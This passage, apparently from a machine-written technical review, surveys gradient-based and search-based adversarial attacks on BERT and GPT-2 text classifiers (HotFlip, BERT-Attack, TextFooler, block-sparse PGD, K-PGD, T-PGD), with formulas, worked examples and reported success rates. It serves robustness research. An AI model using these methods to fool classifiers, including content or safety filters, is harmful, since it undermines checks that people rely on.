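# Attacking BERT text classifiers with projected gradient descent

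## How projected gradient descent works, and why text resists it

Projected gradient descent (PGD) optimises a function under a constraint. It takes a step along the gradient and, if the step ends outside the allowed set, moves to the nearest point inside it. Machine-learning security researchers use it to find adversarial examples, which are inputs very close to ordinary ones that make a trained model give a wrong answer. PGD works well enough on images that it has become the usual test of an image classifier's robustness. Text classifiers make the same sort of mistake, but words are discrete, so a word can't be changed by a small fraction. To run PGD on text, an attacker must decide what to adjust instead of the words themselves, and how to turn the result back into readable text.

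Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, took a one-sentence film review, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality". They turned "contrived situations" into "engineered circumstances" and "totally" into "fully". A small recurrent neural network that had labelled the original negative labelled the new version positive, though any human reader would still take it for a bad review. In their notation, if $F$ is the classifier and $X$ the original text, an adversarial example is a text $X_{\text{adv}}$ with

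$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon,$$

where Sim is some measure of similarity and $\epsilon$ a threshold. The similarity condition carries most of the difficulty. Without it the problem is trivial, since writing a different review will also change the label.

### From tokens to a label

The victim models (those the attacker tries to fool) in most of this research are fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model from Google, or of its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes how the model turns text into a label. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a special classification marker in front. Each token has a number that picks out a row in a large table. That row is the token's embedding, a vector of 768 real numbers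 in the smaller of the two original models. The model adds one vector for the token's position and another that distinguishes the first text from the second when the input is a pair. The sum then goes through 12 transformer layers. In each layer, every position draws on all the others, to its left and to its right.

The last layer outputs one vector per token, but the classifier uses only the vector for the [CLS] marker. The model multiplies this vector by a weight matrix with one row per label to get one raw score, or logit, per label. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the model predicts the label with the highest probability. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, so it rises as that probability falls.

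In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's parameters and gradients, and so can compute gradients as in training, but with the parameters held fixed and the input as the variable. The model is differentiable from the embeddings onward, but the table lookup that produces the embeddings is not differentiable with respect to the token's number. The lookup is equivalent to the matrix product $xE$, where $E$ is the embedding table and $x$ is a one-hot vector with 30,000 entries, a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. This product has a gradient with respect to $x$, and most attempts at gradient attacks on text depend on that gradient.

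### The image version

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave PGD its present standing. An image is a long list $x$ of pixel values with a true label $y$. The attacker may add any perturbation from a set $\mathcal{S}$, and the usual choice is the $\ell_\infty$ ball: no pixel may change by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. Inside that set the attacker looks for the perturbation with the highest loss $L$, by repeating

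$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\, \text{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss. Taking only the sign means that every pixel moves by the same step $\alpha$. The operator $\Pi$ is the projection, the move back to the nearest allowed image. For the $\ell_\infty$ ball it is just clipping: if a pixel started at 0.50, $\varepsilon$ is 0.03 and the steps have carried it to 0.54, it goes back to 0.53. (The attack climbs the loss, and "descent" survives in the name because this is descent on the loss with its sign reversed.)

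The loss surface of a neural network has many local maxima, so the starting point could strongly affect the loss PGD reaches. Mądry and colleagues tested this on two standard sets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR10. They ran PGD from random points in the ball around an image, up to 100,000 of them for a single image. The maxima lay far apart, but their loss values clustered tightly, without outliers. The researchers conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD does. Their experiments don't prove this, and they allow that isolated higher maxima may exist. Still, the results made PGD a standard test of robustness, because a model that withstands PGD probably withstands other gradient attacks too.

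The argument depends on two facts about images. Any point in the ball whose values lie in the legal pixel range is an image that someone could display. The radius $\varepsilon$ also roughly corresponds to how much change a person would see, because a picture looks almost the same if no pixel has changed by more than $\varepsilon$.

### What goes wrong with words

Token numbers are labels in a list. Tokens 2,307 and 2,308 may be unrelated, so increasing a token number slightly is meaningless. The method used on pixels therefore fails if the attacker applies it directly to the tokeniser's output.

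Moving the embeddings instead restores the gradient, but the vocabulary occupies only 30,000 points in a 768-dimensional space, and practically all the rest of that space corresponds to no token. Adding a small perturbation to the embedding of "good" produces a vector that the network can process but nobody can type. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) makes this objection to earlier work that added noise to word embeddings, and reports a relevant experiment. Its attack, which edits characters, fooled an undefended news classifier on 98.16% of texts. Training on noisy embeddings lowered this to 87.43%, while training on real altered texts lowered it to 69.32%. Resistance to perturbed vectors appears to carry over only partly to real text.

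Another problem is that a small distance between embeddings does not guarantee a similar meaning. Embeddings largely reflect the contexts in which words occur, and "good" and "bad" occur in much the same contexts. A small $\ell_\infty$ ball around "good" can therefore include "bad" and exclude a usable synonym. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" reverses the sentiment, so a classifier that then changes its label has made no mistake. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) faced a similar problem in *BERT-ATTACK*, because BERT's own word predictions do not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, and they had to filter out the antonyms with a dictionary. Jin and colleagues used word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to place synonyms close together.

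*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) presents a PGD attack that optimises which words to change and what to replace them with together. The paper adds that the altered text must stay fluent, a requirement with no counterpart in pixel space, and stresses that the two choices are tightly coupled. The best replacement for one word depends on which others have changed, and trying every combination is impractical. Changing exactly five words in a 20-word review, with 50 candidate replacements for each, already gives about 4.8 trillion possible texts.

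### Two things that can move continuously

One option is to optimise the embeddings directly. A text of $L$ tokens has $L$ embedding vectors of 768 numbers each, which can take any values during optimisation. The attacker then turns the vectors into words, for instance by picking the token with the nearest embedding or, as in the attack T-PGD, by having a masked language model decode them.

The other option is to optimise weights over tokens. Each position gets a vector of non-negative weights that sum to 1, instead of a one-hot vector, which puts a 1 on a single token. This relaxation replaces the discrete choice of a token with continuous weights that gradient descent can adjust. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) writes the weights as a matrix $X \in [0,1]^{L \times |\mathbb{T}|}$ whose rows each sum to 1, where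 $|\mathbb{T}|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The network receives $XE$, so a position with weights 0.7 and 0.3 on two tokens enters as the corresponding blend of their embeddings. The permitted weight vectors form a simplex, which is a triangle for three tokens and a tetrahedron for four, with the real tokens at its corners. The blended input can only lie between real embeddings. This region is much smaller than the space available to free embeddings, though most of it still matches no word.

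After a gradient step the weights usually no longer sum to 1, and some may be negative, so the attacker has to project them back onto the simplex. Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang (2013), in *Projection onto the probability simplex*, set out a short exact algorithm for this. Sort the entries from largest to smallest as $u_1 \geq u_2 \geq \dots$ and find the largest $j$ for which

$$u_j + \frac{1}{j}\left(1 - \sum_{i=1}^{j} u_i\right) > 0.$$

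If $\rho$ is that value, the projection adds $\lambda = \frac{1}{\rho}\left(1 - \sum_{i=1}^{\rho} u_i\right)$ to every entry and then sets any negative entries to zero.

Suppose one position in a review holds "story" and the possible tokens are "story", "plot", "tale" and "film". The weights start at (1, 0, 0, 0). A gradient step changes them by (−0.1, 0.5, 0.2, −0.1), which gives (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, −0.1). These add up to 1.5. The test gives 0.9 + (1 − 0.9) = 1.0 for $j=1$ and 0.5 + (1 − 1.4)/2 = 0.3 for $j=2$, both positive. It gives 0.2 + (1 − 1.6)/3 = 0 for $j=3$ and −0.225 for $j=4$, neither of which is positive. So $\rho = 2$ and $\lambda = (1 - 1.4)/2 = -0.2$. Adding −0.2 to all four entries and setting the negative entry to 0 gives (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0).

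The two entries that stayed above zero each fell by 0.2. Equal reductions give the nearest point because, for a given total reduction, they minimize the sum of squared changes across those entries. The other two tokens fell to exactly zero, which helps an attacker who wants to end at a single token. A softmax of the same four numbers would give about (0.39, 0.26, 0.20, 0.15), and it could never bring any token to exactly zero. The projection also takes little compute, since its slowest step is sorting.

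### Losing the attack on the way back to words

The attacker eventually has to turn the weights back into tokens, a step called discretisation. The simplest rule is to take the token with the largest weight at each position. In the example, that token is still "story", the original word. Even if the blend of 0.7 "story" and 0.3 "plot" fooled the classifier, discretisation restores the original review and the attack is lost.

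Even when the heaviest token is a new one, the attack may fail once that token replaces the blend. The gradient steps raised the loss at the blend, and because the network is not linear, that loss is not the weighted average of the losses at the words. With two labels, a classifier changes its answer when the loss on the correct label passes about 0.69, the negative logarithm of one half. If the loss were 0.2 with "story", 0.3 with "plot" and 1.5 with a blend of the two, the blend would fool the classifier but neither word would. The error compounds over a sentence because the optimiser chose the weights at each position to work with blends at the other positions.

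Hou and colleagues likewise describe the optimisation problem with relaxed discrete constraints as only an approximation of the original task. Geisler and colleagues, who attack generative language models, found discrete attacks much harder to find than relaxed ones. They therefore discretise after every step, compute the loss on the resulting tokens and keep the best discrete sequence so far. Attack methods differ at least as much in how they handle this conversion as in how they take the gradient step.

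### HotFlip: a gradient without the journey

An attacker can also use gradients without ever leaving the set of real texts. HotFlip, the attack of Ebrahimi and colleagues, does this, and later papers use it as a baseline. Swapping token $a$ for token $b$ at position $i$ means subtracting 1 from one entry of a one-hot vector and adding 1 to another. To first order, the change in the loss $J$ is then the difference between two entries of the gradient, and HotFlip selects the swap with the largest difference:

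$$\max_{i,b}\; \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i}^{(b)} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i}^{(a)}.$$

Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote this score for characters. *OutFlip* (2021), which uses HotFlip to generate training data, applies it to whole words and also requires the two words to be similar enough and the same part of speech. In terms of embeddings, the score is $(e_b - e_a) \cdot g_i$, where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two tokens' embeddings and $g_i$ is the gradient at that position.

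One forward pass and one backward pass through the network are enough to estimate how much each possible swap would change the loss, whereas measuring the swaps exactly in a text of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 30,000 would take about 600,000 forward passes. To make several changes, HotFlip runs a beam search, which keeps a handful of the most promising partly altered texts and computes a fresh gradient for each after every swap. The estimates can be inaccurate because a gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of a point, and a word swap moves the input outside that neighbourhood.

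With beam search, the method fooled a news classifier on more than 90% of texts by changing characters, even when an attack counted only if the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer reached 0.9. It did badly when changing words. In attacks on a convolutional network for film-review sentiment, Ebrahimi and colleagues required the old and new words to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and they barred swaps of very common words such as "the". This produced 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews that the network had classified correctly. They concluded that such examples pose less of a threat to word-level models, but the 2% figure depends heavily on how strict the rules are.

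### BERT-Attack: search without a gradient

BERT-Attack, by Li and colleagues, needs no gradient at all. The attacker sends texts to the victim and reads off the logits, which makes it a black-box attack. It begins by ranking the words. For each word $w_i$ in the text $S$, the attacker replaces it with the mask symbol and records how far the logit $o_y$ of the correct label falls:

$$I_{w_i} = o_y(S) - o_y(S_{\setminus w_i}).$$

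A large fall marks an important word, and the attack starts with the most important words. On MNLI, a benchmark where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the attack cut the victim's accuracy to 7.9% in this order. It cut accuracy only to 20.2% when the words were in random order, and to 27.2% when the least important came first.

The replacements come from a masked language model, such as BERT in its original state, which is trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. Li and colleagues leave the text unmasked when generating replacements. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well, whereas a prediction made with "cat" in place stays closer to its meaning. Leaving the text intact also lets the model produce candidates for every position in a single pass. BERT can do this partly because of how Devlin and colleagues trained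 it. Of the tokens it had to predict, they left one in ten unchanged and replaced another one in ten with a random token, so its training included predicting words at positions that were not masked.

The attacker removes very common words and, in sentiment tasks, known antonyms from the $K$ likeliest candidates, then tries the rest on the victim model one at a time. The attack ends if a candidate changes the label. Otherwise, the attacker keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's logit the most and moves on to the next word. BERT splits some words into several pieces. A word with $t$ pieces and $K$ candidates for each has $K^t$ possible combinations, which the attacker first ranks by their fluency under the masked language model.

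This greedy search computes the ranking once, on the original text, and never revisits a swap, so it can miss pairs of changes that work only together. *Breaking BERT* (2025), which describes an attack on Twitter sentiment classification, still reviews it among the main earlier attacks on BERT. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, changing only "story" to "plot" in a long, hostile review made a fine-tuned BERT classify the review as positive. In another, changing "highly recommend" to "inordinately recommend" switched the label from positive to negative. The second swap is less convincing because "inordinately" is a faintly disapproving word.

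### How researchers score an attack

The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal. Many papers instead report accuracy under attack, the share of all test inputs that the victim model still classifies correctly. If the attacker skips inputs that the model already gets wrong, it is easy to convert between the two. For example, BERT-Attack reduced a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy on IMDB film reviews from 90.9% to 11.4%, so it succeeded on 79.5/90.9, or about 87%, of the reviews that the model had classified correctly. The table gives Li and colleagues' 2020 results for their own attack and for Jin and colleagues' TextFooler, which chooses replacement words whose vectors are close to those of the originals.

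| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | BERT-Attack | 90.9% | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 | 0.86 |
| IMDB film reviews | TextFooler | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 0.86 |
| Yelp reviews | BERT-Attack | 95.6% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 | 0.77 |
| Yelp reviews | TextFooler | 95.6% | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 | 0.74 |
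| AG News topics | BERT-Attack | 94.2% | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 | 0.63 |
| AG News topics | TextFooler | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 | 0.57 |

A success rate means little without the attack budget, the largest number or share of words that the attacker may change. *TextGrad* tests attacks on BERT using SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences. When the budget rose from 5% to 25% of the words, BERT-Attack's success rate rose from 19.40% to 86.44% and HotFlip's from 9.26% to 56.07%. HotFlip's success rate here is far above its 2% in 2017, but this test used a different victim and took candidate words from a masked language model instead of applying the strict similarity rule. Such differences make results from different papers hard to compare. On AG News, Li and colleagues' results imply a success rate of about 89% for BERT-Attack, while Hou and colleagues measured 62.41% with a 25% budget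 and their own fine-tuned BERT.

The share of words changed is a crude measure of how much of the original text remains. The query count is the number of times the attacker ran the victim model on a candidate text. It is a fair way to compare the computation used by two black-box attacks. Running time is better for comparing BERT-Attack with PGD, because PGD spends its time on backward passes, which the query count reflects poorly.

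Jin and colleagues and Li and colleagues both measure sentence similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into a vector. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors of the original and altered texts. Jin and colleagues found that this score correlates closely with the share of words changed, with an $R^2$ of 0.94 across their classification results. They took this as a sign that both measures work, but it could equally mean that the similarity score adds little to a count of the changed words. They also found the score less stable on texts of ten words or fewer.

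Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value usually means more fluent prose. Hou and colleagues compute it with a version of GPT-2, a generative model from 2019. On SST-2, the altered texts from HotFlip averaged 278 and those from BERT-Attack 411, although BERT-Attack succeeded far more often. An attack that succeeds only on easy cases may look fluent for that reason alone. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether an altered text keeps its meaning, since "this was a bad movie" is as fluent as "this was a good movie".

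Human readers have to judge whether an altered text still fits its original label, because these numbers don't measure that. Li and colleagues had three people label 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of two datasets. The readers' accuracy fell from 0.91 on the original texts to 0.85 on the altered ones for IMDB, and from 0.90 to 0.70 for MNLI. They attribute the larger drop to the words that the two sentences of an MNLI pair often share, since changing one of those words disturbs the relation that the reader has to judge. Some of the attack's successes on MNLI were probably texts whose original label was no longer correct.

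## Moving embeddings and projecting them onto real words

Researchers moved word embeddings along the gradient to train classifiers before they used the method to attack them. In adversarial training, the trainer perturbs each training text to increase the loss, then trains the model to classify it correctly anyway. Takeru Miyato and colleagues applied this to text by adding $\epsilon g/\|g\|$ to a text's embeddings, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to all the text's embeddings. This made classifiers more accurate on ordinary text. But the perturbed embeddings didn't match any words, so nobody could read the perturbed sentences.

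### Directions that lead to words

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, allowed only perturbations made up of steps towards existing words. For a word with embedding $w$ and another word with embedding $w_k$, they take the unit vector that points from one to the other and build the perturbation $r$ as a weighted sum:

$$d_k = \frac{w_k - w}{\|w_k - w\|_2}, \qquad r = \sum_k \alpha_k d_k.$$

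Sato and colleagues set the weights $\alpha_k$ from the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights, so a word gets a large weight if the loss rises steeply in its direction. Computing the directions between all pairs of words would take time proportional to the square of the vocabulary size, so they use only about ten nearest neighbours of each word.

The classifier was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time. On IMDB film reviews, its error rate was 7.05% without adversarial training, 6.12% with Miyato's perturbations and 6.08% with the restricted ones, so the restriction did not reduce accuracy there. The restriction also made the perturbations readable. In one positive review, the perturbation of "better" had its largest weight on "worse". Miyato's method, by contrast, pushed "practise" towards the misspelling "UNFORTUNETELY" in a sentence with a grammatical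 error.

Readable perturbations still have to be turned into adversarial texts, and a swap such as "better" for "worse" may well change the correct label. To produce texts, Sato and colleagues found the word with the largest perturbation and replaced it with the word it was moving towards. Changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" turned a negative prediction positive, which is a real error by the classifier. They show a few such texts but give no success rate.

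The weights $\alpha_k$ can be negative, as Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, pointed out, so the perturbation can also carry a word away from its neighbours. Their method, sparsified projected gradient descent, allows each word one direction only. It starts from Miyato's raw perturbation $r_i$ for word $i$, finds the neighbour direction $u_i^*$ that fits it best, and keeps the part of $r_i$ that lies along that direction:

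$$\hat r_i = (r_i \cdot u_i^*)\,u_i^*.$$

It then keeps the largest perturbations in the text and sets the rest to zero. In the main experiment, it kept a quarter of the perturbations.

Barham and Feizi also used an LSTM and IMDB reviews. Accuracy after training was 93.54%, compared with 93.58% for either of the older methods. Under a language model, the original reviews had an average perplexity of 117.93 and the perturbed ones 119.02. Miyato's perturbations averaged 122.53 and Sato's 123.86. The perturbed vectors usually stayed closer to the original word than to any other, so projecting them onto the nearest word would undo the attack. To get readable text, Barham and Feizi instead replace each word with the neighbour its vector moved towards. This is a much larger change than the one the classifier processed, so an error on the perturbed vectors is weak evidence that the classifier would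 also misclassify the finished text.

### Jumping straight to a synonym

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method against Synonym Substitution based Text Attacks*, avoid the problem by considering only direct replacements of one word with another. They score a synonym $\hat w$ of the word $w$ by multiplying the length of the gradient by the distance from $w$ to $\hat w$ measured along the gradient. The product, $(\hat w - w) \cdot \nabla_w J$, is HotFlip's estimate restricted to a list of synonyms. The "projection" in the method's name refers to this measurement along the gradient, whereas projection in PGD moves a point back into an allowed set.

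The list for each word contains every word within a distance of 0.5, measured with the kind of adjusted word vectors that Jin and colleagues used. The attacker makes the highest-scoring swap, computes a new gradient and repeats until the label changes, changing at most 25% of the words. Each list is based on the original word, so repeated swaps at one position can't gradually lead to an unrelated word.

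Wang and colleagues tested the Fast Gradient Projection Method on three models, none of them BERT. On 200 AG News texts, it cut accuracy from 87.5% to 37.5% for a convolutional network, from 90.5% to 31.0% for an LSTM and from 88.5% to 32.0% for a bidirectional LSTM. An older gradient attack, which compares only the signs of the gradient and of the word difference, left accuracy between 61.5% and 72.0% with the same kind of synonym restriction. A genetic algorithm that repeatedly queries the model lowered accuracy further than either, to between 25.5% and 30.0%. But on the bidirectional LSTM it took more than 25 hours to process the 200 texts, compared with 29 seconds for the Fast Gradient Projection Method.

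That speed let Wang and colleagues generate new adversarial texts throughout training. The convolutional network trained this way kept 88.0% accuracy under the same attack, and its accuracy on the full, unaltered test set fell only from 92.3% to 91.8%.

### The block-sparse attack

Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2022), in *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers*, brought the method closer to PGD on images. Their attack repeatedly lets every embedding move in any direction, then projects each one onto the embedding of a real token. It uses no synonym list, so only the projection and a penalty on the size of the change keep the new text close to the original.

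Let $e_x$ be the sequence of embeddings for a text of $n$ tokens and $r = [r_1, \dots, r_n]$ the perturbation, with one vector, or block, per token. The attack looks for

$$\min_{e_{x'} \in \mathcal{E}_V} \; -\mathcal{L}_f(e_{x'}, y) + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|r_i\|_2, \qquad e_{x'} = e_x + r.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the classifier's loss on the correct label $y$, and $\mathcal{E}_V$ is the set of embeddings of the tokens in the vocabulary. Minimising the first term raises the classifier's loss. The second term is the total distance the tokens have moved, weighted by $\alpha$.

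The penalty favours a few large moves over many small ones because it adds the lengths without squaring them. Moving one token by a distance of 1 gives a total of 1, while moving four tokens by 0.5 each gives 2, although the squared distances sum to 1 in both cases. The penalty also pulls a displaced token back with the same force $\alpha$ however short the displacement, whereas the pull of a squared penalty would fade near zero. Roughly speaking, a token stays displaced only if moving it raises the classifier's loss faster than $\alpha$. Within a single token's embedding, the penalty does not favour changing only a few of the numbers. This suits text, since replacing a token usually changes all the numbers in its embedding.

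The search starts at the original embeddings and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the whole objective and move all the embeddings against it.
2. Replace each moved vector $e_{g,i}$ with the token embedding that has the highest cosine similarity to it:

$$e_{p,i} = \underset{e \in \mathcal{E}_V}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; \frac{e^\top e_{g,i}}{\|e\|_2 \, \|e_{g,i}\|_2}.$$

3. Run the classifier on the resulting tokens and stop if the label has changed.
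4. If this sequence of tokens has not come up before, continue from the projected embeddings. If it has, continue from the unprojected ones.

(The published formula has "argmin" in place of "argmax", but the text describes the search for the closest token.)

The last step, continuing from the unprojected vectors, prevents an endless loop. A small gradient step often leaves every vector closest to its original token, so the projection restores the original text. Restarting from that text would produce the same gradient and the same result. Without the restart, small steps can add up until at least one vector is closer to a different token.

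Sadrizadeh and colleagues begin with a large $\alpha$ and lower it if the attack fails, using the values 10, 8, 5 and 2, each divided by the length of the text. They allow two learning rates, 0.15 and 0.3, and use Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each coordinate. On AG News, a higher $\alpha$ led to fewer changed tokens and texts more similar to the originals, but fewer successful attacks.

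### When the nearest word lowers the loss

A step can raise the loss at the unprojected point and still end at a worse word than the one it started from. Suppose a sentiment classifier correctly labels "a slow film" negative, and embeddings have only two coordinates. Put "slow" at (0, 0), "dull" at (0.6, 0.4) and "leisurely" at (1.2, 0.1). In this region, let the loss on the correct label be

$$L(x_1, x_2) = 0.4 + x_1 - 4x_2^2.$$

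The loss at "slow" is 0.4, and the gradient there is (1, 0). A step of size 0.5 moves the embedding to (0.5, 0), where the loss is 0.9, above the 0.69 needed to change the label. The distance from this point to "dull" is 0.41, to "slow" 0.50 and to "leisurely" 0.71. The projection therefore picks "dull", where the loss is 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.64 = 0.36, so the classifier is now more confident in the correct label than it was at the start. "Leisurely" has a loss of 1.56 and would have changed the label.

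Some algebra shows where the choice comes from. If $a$ is the current embedding, $g$ the gradient of the loss and $\eta$ the step size, the token closest to $a + \eta g$ in a straight line is the token $z$ that maximises

$$g \cdot (z - a) - \frac{1}{2\eta}\|z - a\|^2.$$

The first part is the HotFlip score, and the second is a penalty for distance. HotFlip would have chosen "leisurely", which scores 1.2 against 0.6 for "dull", but the projection did not because "leisurely" was too far away. A step size of 1 would halve the penalty, and the projection would then also pick "leisurely". Larger steps therefore make projection behave more like HotFlip, with the same risk of relying on a gradient far from where the attacker computed it.

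The current token scores 0 in this formula, so the estimated change in loss for the highest-scoring token is never negative. In the example, the loss fell only because the loss function is curved, which the linear estimate ignores. Cosine similarity, which Sadrizadeh and colleagues use, offers less protection against a falling loss because it ignores the length of the vectors. It can select a token whose vector points in the right direction but differs so much in length that even the linear estimate is negative.

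Repeating the step can fix the mistake. At "dull" the gradient is (1, −3.2), and another step of 0.5 leads to (1.1, −1.2). The nearest word is now "leisurely", and the attack succeeds. This is easy with three words in two dimensions, but success is not guaranteed with tens of thousands of tokens in 768 dimensions and other positions changing at the same time.

### Results on GPT-2

Sadrizadeh and colleagues attacked GPT-2, fine-tuned separately on each dataset to output a label. GPT-2 is a transformer like BERT, but it processes text only from left to right. The researchers compared their attack with GBDA, which optimises a probability distribution over tokens at each position. Similarity in the table is the Universal Sentence Encoder score.

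| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy under block-sparse attack | Similarity | Accuracy under GBDA | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.8% | 0.4% | 0.87 | 6.6% | 0.90 |
| MNLI, premise altered | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.85 | 2.8% | 0.82 |
| MNLI, hypothesis altered | 81.7% | 1.3% | 0.82 | 11.0% | 0.88 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.8% | 1.8% | 0.87 | 2.9% | 0.94 |

These accuracies imply success rates between 96% and nearly 100%. The block-sparse attack beat GBDA in three of the four cases, but in those three its texts were less similar to the originals than GBDA's were. GBDA might have succeeded more often if it had changed the texts as much, so the comparison doesn't show which search is better.

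The attack has no fixed limit on the number of changed tokens and loosens its settings after each failure, so its success rates are hard to compare with those measured under a 25% limit. Sadrizadeh and colleagues count an attack as failed if the similarity drops below a threshold, but they do not give the threshold's value. They also did not ask human readers whether the original labels still applied.

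Their own examples suggest that this matters. One MNLI premise describes a large outdoor amphitheatre that stages rock concerts in summer. The hypothesis says that "most" rock concerts take place there, which the premise neither supports nor contradicts. The attack changed "most" to "many", and GPT-2's answer changed from neutral to entailment. Many people would also choose entailment for the new sentence. A Yelp example is more convincing as an attack. A reviewer who recommended eating elsewhere had given the restaurant "5 stars for history, 0 for food quality", and changing the 0 to a 1 made GPT-2 classify the review as positive with 96.54% confidence.

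In an AG News example, "Linux" became "PC". Like "good" and "bad", the words in each of these three swaps appear in similar contexts but have different meanings.

The method needs only gradients and an embedding table, so an attacker could run it on BERT without changing the algorithm. The GPT-2 results are a poor guide to how often it would succeed on BERT, because the two models have different vocabularies and embeddings.

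### The cost of finding the nearest token

An exact projection compares each moved vector with every token in the vocabulary. With $V$ tokens and $d$ numbers per embedding, this takes on the order of $Vd$ multiplications per position at every step. The smallest GPT-2 model has 50,257 tokens and 768 numbers per embedding, which gives about 39 million multiplications. An AG News text of average length, 43 tokens, takes about 1.7 billion per step.

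*K-PGD*, an anonymous manuscript from around September 2025, proposes a shortcut for the attack of Sadrizadeh and colleagues. It is marked as under review for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. ICLR (2026) has since reported that 5,355 submissions were accepted, 8,408 rejected and 5,042 withdrawn. The manuscript does not show whether it was accepted, so its claims may not have passed peer review.

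The shortcut uses k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts vectors into $K$ clusters, each around an average point called a centroid. Before the attack, the attacker scales all token embeddings to length 1 and clusters them once. After each gradient step, the attacker compares the moved vector with the centroids and searches only the tokens in the $M$ closest clusters. This reduces the computation from $Vd$ to about $Kd + (MV/K)d$. With $K$ = 1,024 and $M$ = 10, a GPT-2 attack would need roughly 1,500 comparisons per position instead of 50,257.

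The nearest token may be in a cluster that the shortlist left out, and *K-PGD* gives a bound on the resulting error. Let $\tilde u$ be the moved vector scaled to length 1, $c_k$ the centroid of cluster $k$ and $R_k$ the distance from that centroid to its farthest token. Then no token in the cluster can have a similarity to $\tilde u$ above $\tilde u \cdot c_k + R_k$ or below $\tilde u \cdot c_k - R_k$. The most that the shortlist can lose in similarity is therefore

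$$\varepsilon = \max\left\{\max_{k \text{ left out}} (\tilde u \cdot c_k + R_k) - \max_{j \text{ kept}} (\tilde u \cdot c_j - R_j),\; 0\right\}.$$

If the best kept centroid scores 0.8, the best one left out scores 0.6 and both clusters have a radius of 0.3, the bound is (0.6 + 0.3) − (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.4. That is too loose to show much about which token the search missed, and the bound becomes useful only when the clusters are tight.

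The manuscript derives a convergence result from these errors. If the loss is smooth and the step size small enough, the smallest squared step that the attack takes in $T$ iterations is at most a constant times $1/T$, plus a floor set by the average projection error. This limits how far the attack is still moving, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier makes a mistake, since an attack that never left the original text would also satisfy the bound. Sadrizadeh and colleagues store earlier sentences to escape that situation.

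Speeding up the projection would also save less than the manuscript suggests by calling it PGD's main bottleneck. The 12 transformer layers of the smallest GPT-2 contain about 85 million weights. Sending one token forward through them and the gradient back takes around 170 million multiplications, while the exact projection takes 39 million. By this rough count, eliminating the projection would remove less than a fifth of the arithmetic. The share is lower for the smaller original BERT, which has layers of the same size and a vocabulary of only 30,000 tokens. Memory use and inefficient code could change the running times.

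In the test on GPT-2 as a text classifier, the shortlist version succeeded more often than ordinary PGD in all 11 settings. The success rate rose from 61.5% to 85.5% in the first setting and from 93.0% to 96.5% in the last. Time per iteration fell in seven settings and rose in four, in one case from 0.177 to 0.750 seconds.

These figures are difficult to interpret. The settings run from 10 to 20, and the manuscript gives the initial number of clusters as 2 to that power. Settings of 16 and above therefore mean at least 65,536 clusters, which is more than the number of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, and comparing a vector with that many centroids would take longer than the exact search. Ordinary PGD uses no clusters, yet its success rate also changes from setting to setting. The pseudocode uses $K$ for both the number of clusters and the maximum number of iterations, so the settings may partly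 reflect how long each attack ran. The manuscript also calls the third dataset SNLI in one paragraph and AG News in the next, and it doesn't separate the results by dataset. The shortlist is a sensible way to speed up a nearest-token search, but this experiment doesn't establish how much time it saves or why it would make an attack more successful.

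## Perturbing embeddings and decoding them with a masked language model: T-PGD

The block-sparse attack converts each perturbed vector to the closest token, ignoring the rest of the sentence. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, instead use a masked language model, whose choice of word also depends on the neighbouring words. They call their attack Textual Projected Gradient Descent, or T-PGD. The paper first appeared as a preprint in October 2021 and attacks BERT and three similar models from 2019.

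T-PGD computes gradients on a local proxy, a separate BERT that the attacker fine-tunes on a similar task, rather than on the victim model. The victim returns only its predicted label for each text. T-PGD is therefore a transfer attack, but the attacker can try many candidate texts on the victim until one works.

### Reading words from a middle layer

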